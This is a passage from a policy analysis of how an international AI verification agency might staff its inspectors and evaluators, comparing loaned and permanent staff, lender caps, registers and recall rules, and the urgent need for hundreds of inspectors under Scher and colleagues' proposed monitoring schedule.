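| Caps per lender | Jobs may stay empty while the agency looks elsewhere | The agency or other lenders fill the gap | More national vetting systems to reconcile | Leaves room for others, if they can afford to lend |
| Agency-led selection | Adds weeks or months | A small cost for recruiters | The best candidate may fail vetting | Good, if anyone can apply |
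| Public registers | Almost no delay | Almost no cost | Some names must stay secret | Good, since every member sees who lends whom |
| Notice before recall | Lenders may take longer to agree | Lenders keep paying during the notice period | The agency may have to end access at once | Gives all members time to find a replacement |
| Restrictions on the next job | Fewer people apply | Staff may need pay while they wait | Delays the use of secrets but cannot erase them | Hard on people from countries with few AI employers |

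Permanent posts do the most to protect the agency's judgement. The best objection to them is that knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. An evaluator who left an AI company five years ago may not know how companies now train their models. Contracts of, say, five years would help, and the agency could borrow specialists with more recent experience to advise its evaluators, who would still make the decisions.

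A pooled fund stops donors from choosing who is hired, but they may then give less. The UN's trust fund for officers from developing countries had paid for only four people by late 1996. An AI agency could require anyone who lends a specialist to pay into its fund as well, though that might put off some lenders.

Limiting loaned staff to certain functions may not keep them away from secret data, because jobs overlap. A tool-builder, for example, may need to test her software on real training records, which are secret. The agency would therefore have to check what each person can open on its computer system, whatever their job title.

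The best argument against a cap per lender is that AI expertise is concentrated in a few countries. If most of the available qualified evaluators come from the United States, a strict cap could leave the agency with fewer or weaker evaluators. But the agency could also hire Americans directly, rather than on loan from their government, and these hires would not count toward the cap.

Letting the agency choose loaned staff helps less than it seems to, because the lender still decides whom to offer. If the agency advertised the posts openly, it would see who else is available.

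A public register could tell foreign intelligence services whom to approach, so the agency could leave out names and publish only the number of people on loan by lender and type of work. In a very small unit even the number could identify someone, so the agency might give those details to member governments in confidence. The register should list the lender as well as the person's nationality, since some lenders, such as Norway at the UN, pay for people from other countries.

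A government may recall its loaned staff before the notice period ends, and the United States recalled its staff from WHO long before its formal exit. The agency might not want them to stay anyway, since someone whose government has just turned against the agency should probably not keep access to its files. The agency would do better to ask lenders for a deposit in advance. At the cost in the example, a deposit of six months' salary for each of six evaluators would give it €750,000 to pay for replacements.

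Restrictions on an inspector's next job conflict with loans, because loaned staff are meant to return to their lender. A complete ban on returning would end loans altogether. The agency could instead bar inspectors, for a year after they leave, from working on any product or facility they had examined. It could not discipline them once they had left, so the lender would have to agree to enforce the rule. Companies would have more reason than other lenders to break it, which supports WHO's refusal to accept any secondments from them.

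### If the agency had to start at once

Most of these rules assume that the agency has time to recruit, but Scher and colleagues propose a schedule that leaves much less. On the first day of the agreement, inspectors would begin monitoring every group of chips with more computing power than 10,000 H100s. They would reach groups above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Smaller groups would take up to two years.

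Keeping one inspector on site day and night requires about five staff, allowing for shifts and leave. If 50 data centres each needed one American and one Chinese inspector at all times, the two governments would have to find 500 people between them. A new agency could not recruit that many by its first day.

One argument for relying heavily on loaned staff is that they let a new body start work quickly. UNSCOM's loaned experts achieved a great deal even though the agency started from nothing, whereas UNMOVIC had more than two years to recruit before its inspections began. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, a few months without inspections could be worse than some bias or a few leaks from loaned staff, because a company could use that time to finish a prohibited model or hide its chips.

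This argument needs evidence that loans would be faster and that the agency could not hire enough people in time, even for evaluation, which needs few staff. Governments would also have to find the people they lend, and a state may refuse to let a rival's officials into its data centres. The UN's delays in filling posts are a poor guide, because an emergency agency could write faster hiring rules for itself.

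One argument for refusing loans is that the first staff choose the tests, design the computer systems and decide what counts as a suspicious result. Their successors inherit those choices, perhaps without knowing the reasons for them. Temporary loans also tend to last, as many did at the UN even after the General Assembly restricted them to specialised expertise and urgent new mandates. An agency that relies on one government for its first inspectors could also lose them during the emergency that made it borrow them.

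Advocates of a complete ban would have to show that early choices by loaned staff favour the lender and persist after the staff leave. Nobody seems to have studied this. UNMOVIC's break with UNSCOM's methods suggests that a successor agency can abandon its predecessor's methods, although doing so took a new Security Council resolution and a long pause in inspections. Advocates would also have to show that an agency without loaned staff could protect the public in its first months, which is harder when a violation might be irreversible.

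Separating the jobs reduces the conflict between the two cases. The 500 people at the data centres would mostly guard doors and count chips, and the agency could gradually replace them with its own trained staff. It would need far fewer people to lead evaluations, manage access to secret files and close inquiries into unexplained results, but early bias would do the most harm in those posts. Scher and colleagues already want states to train personnel before the agreement takes effect. The agency could use those months to advertise its first 20 or 30 permanent posts, and would also learn how many qualified people apply, what pay they expect and how long vetting takes.
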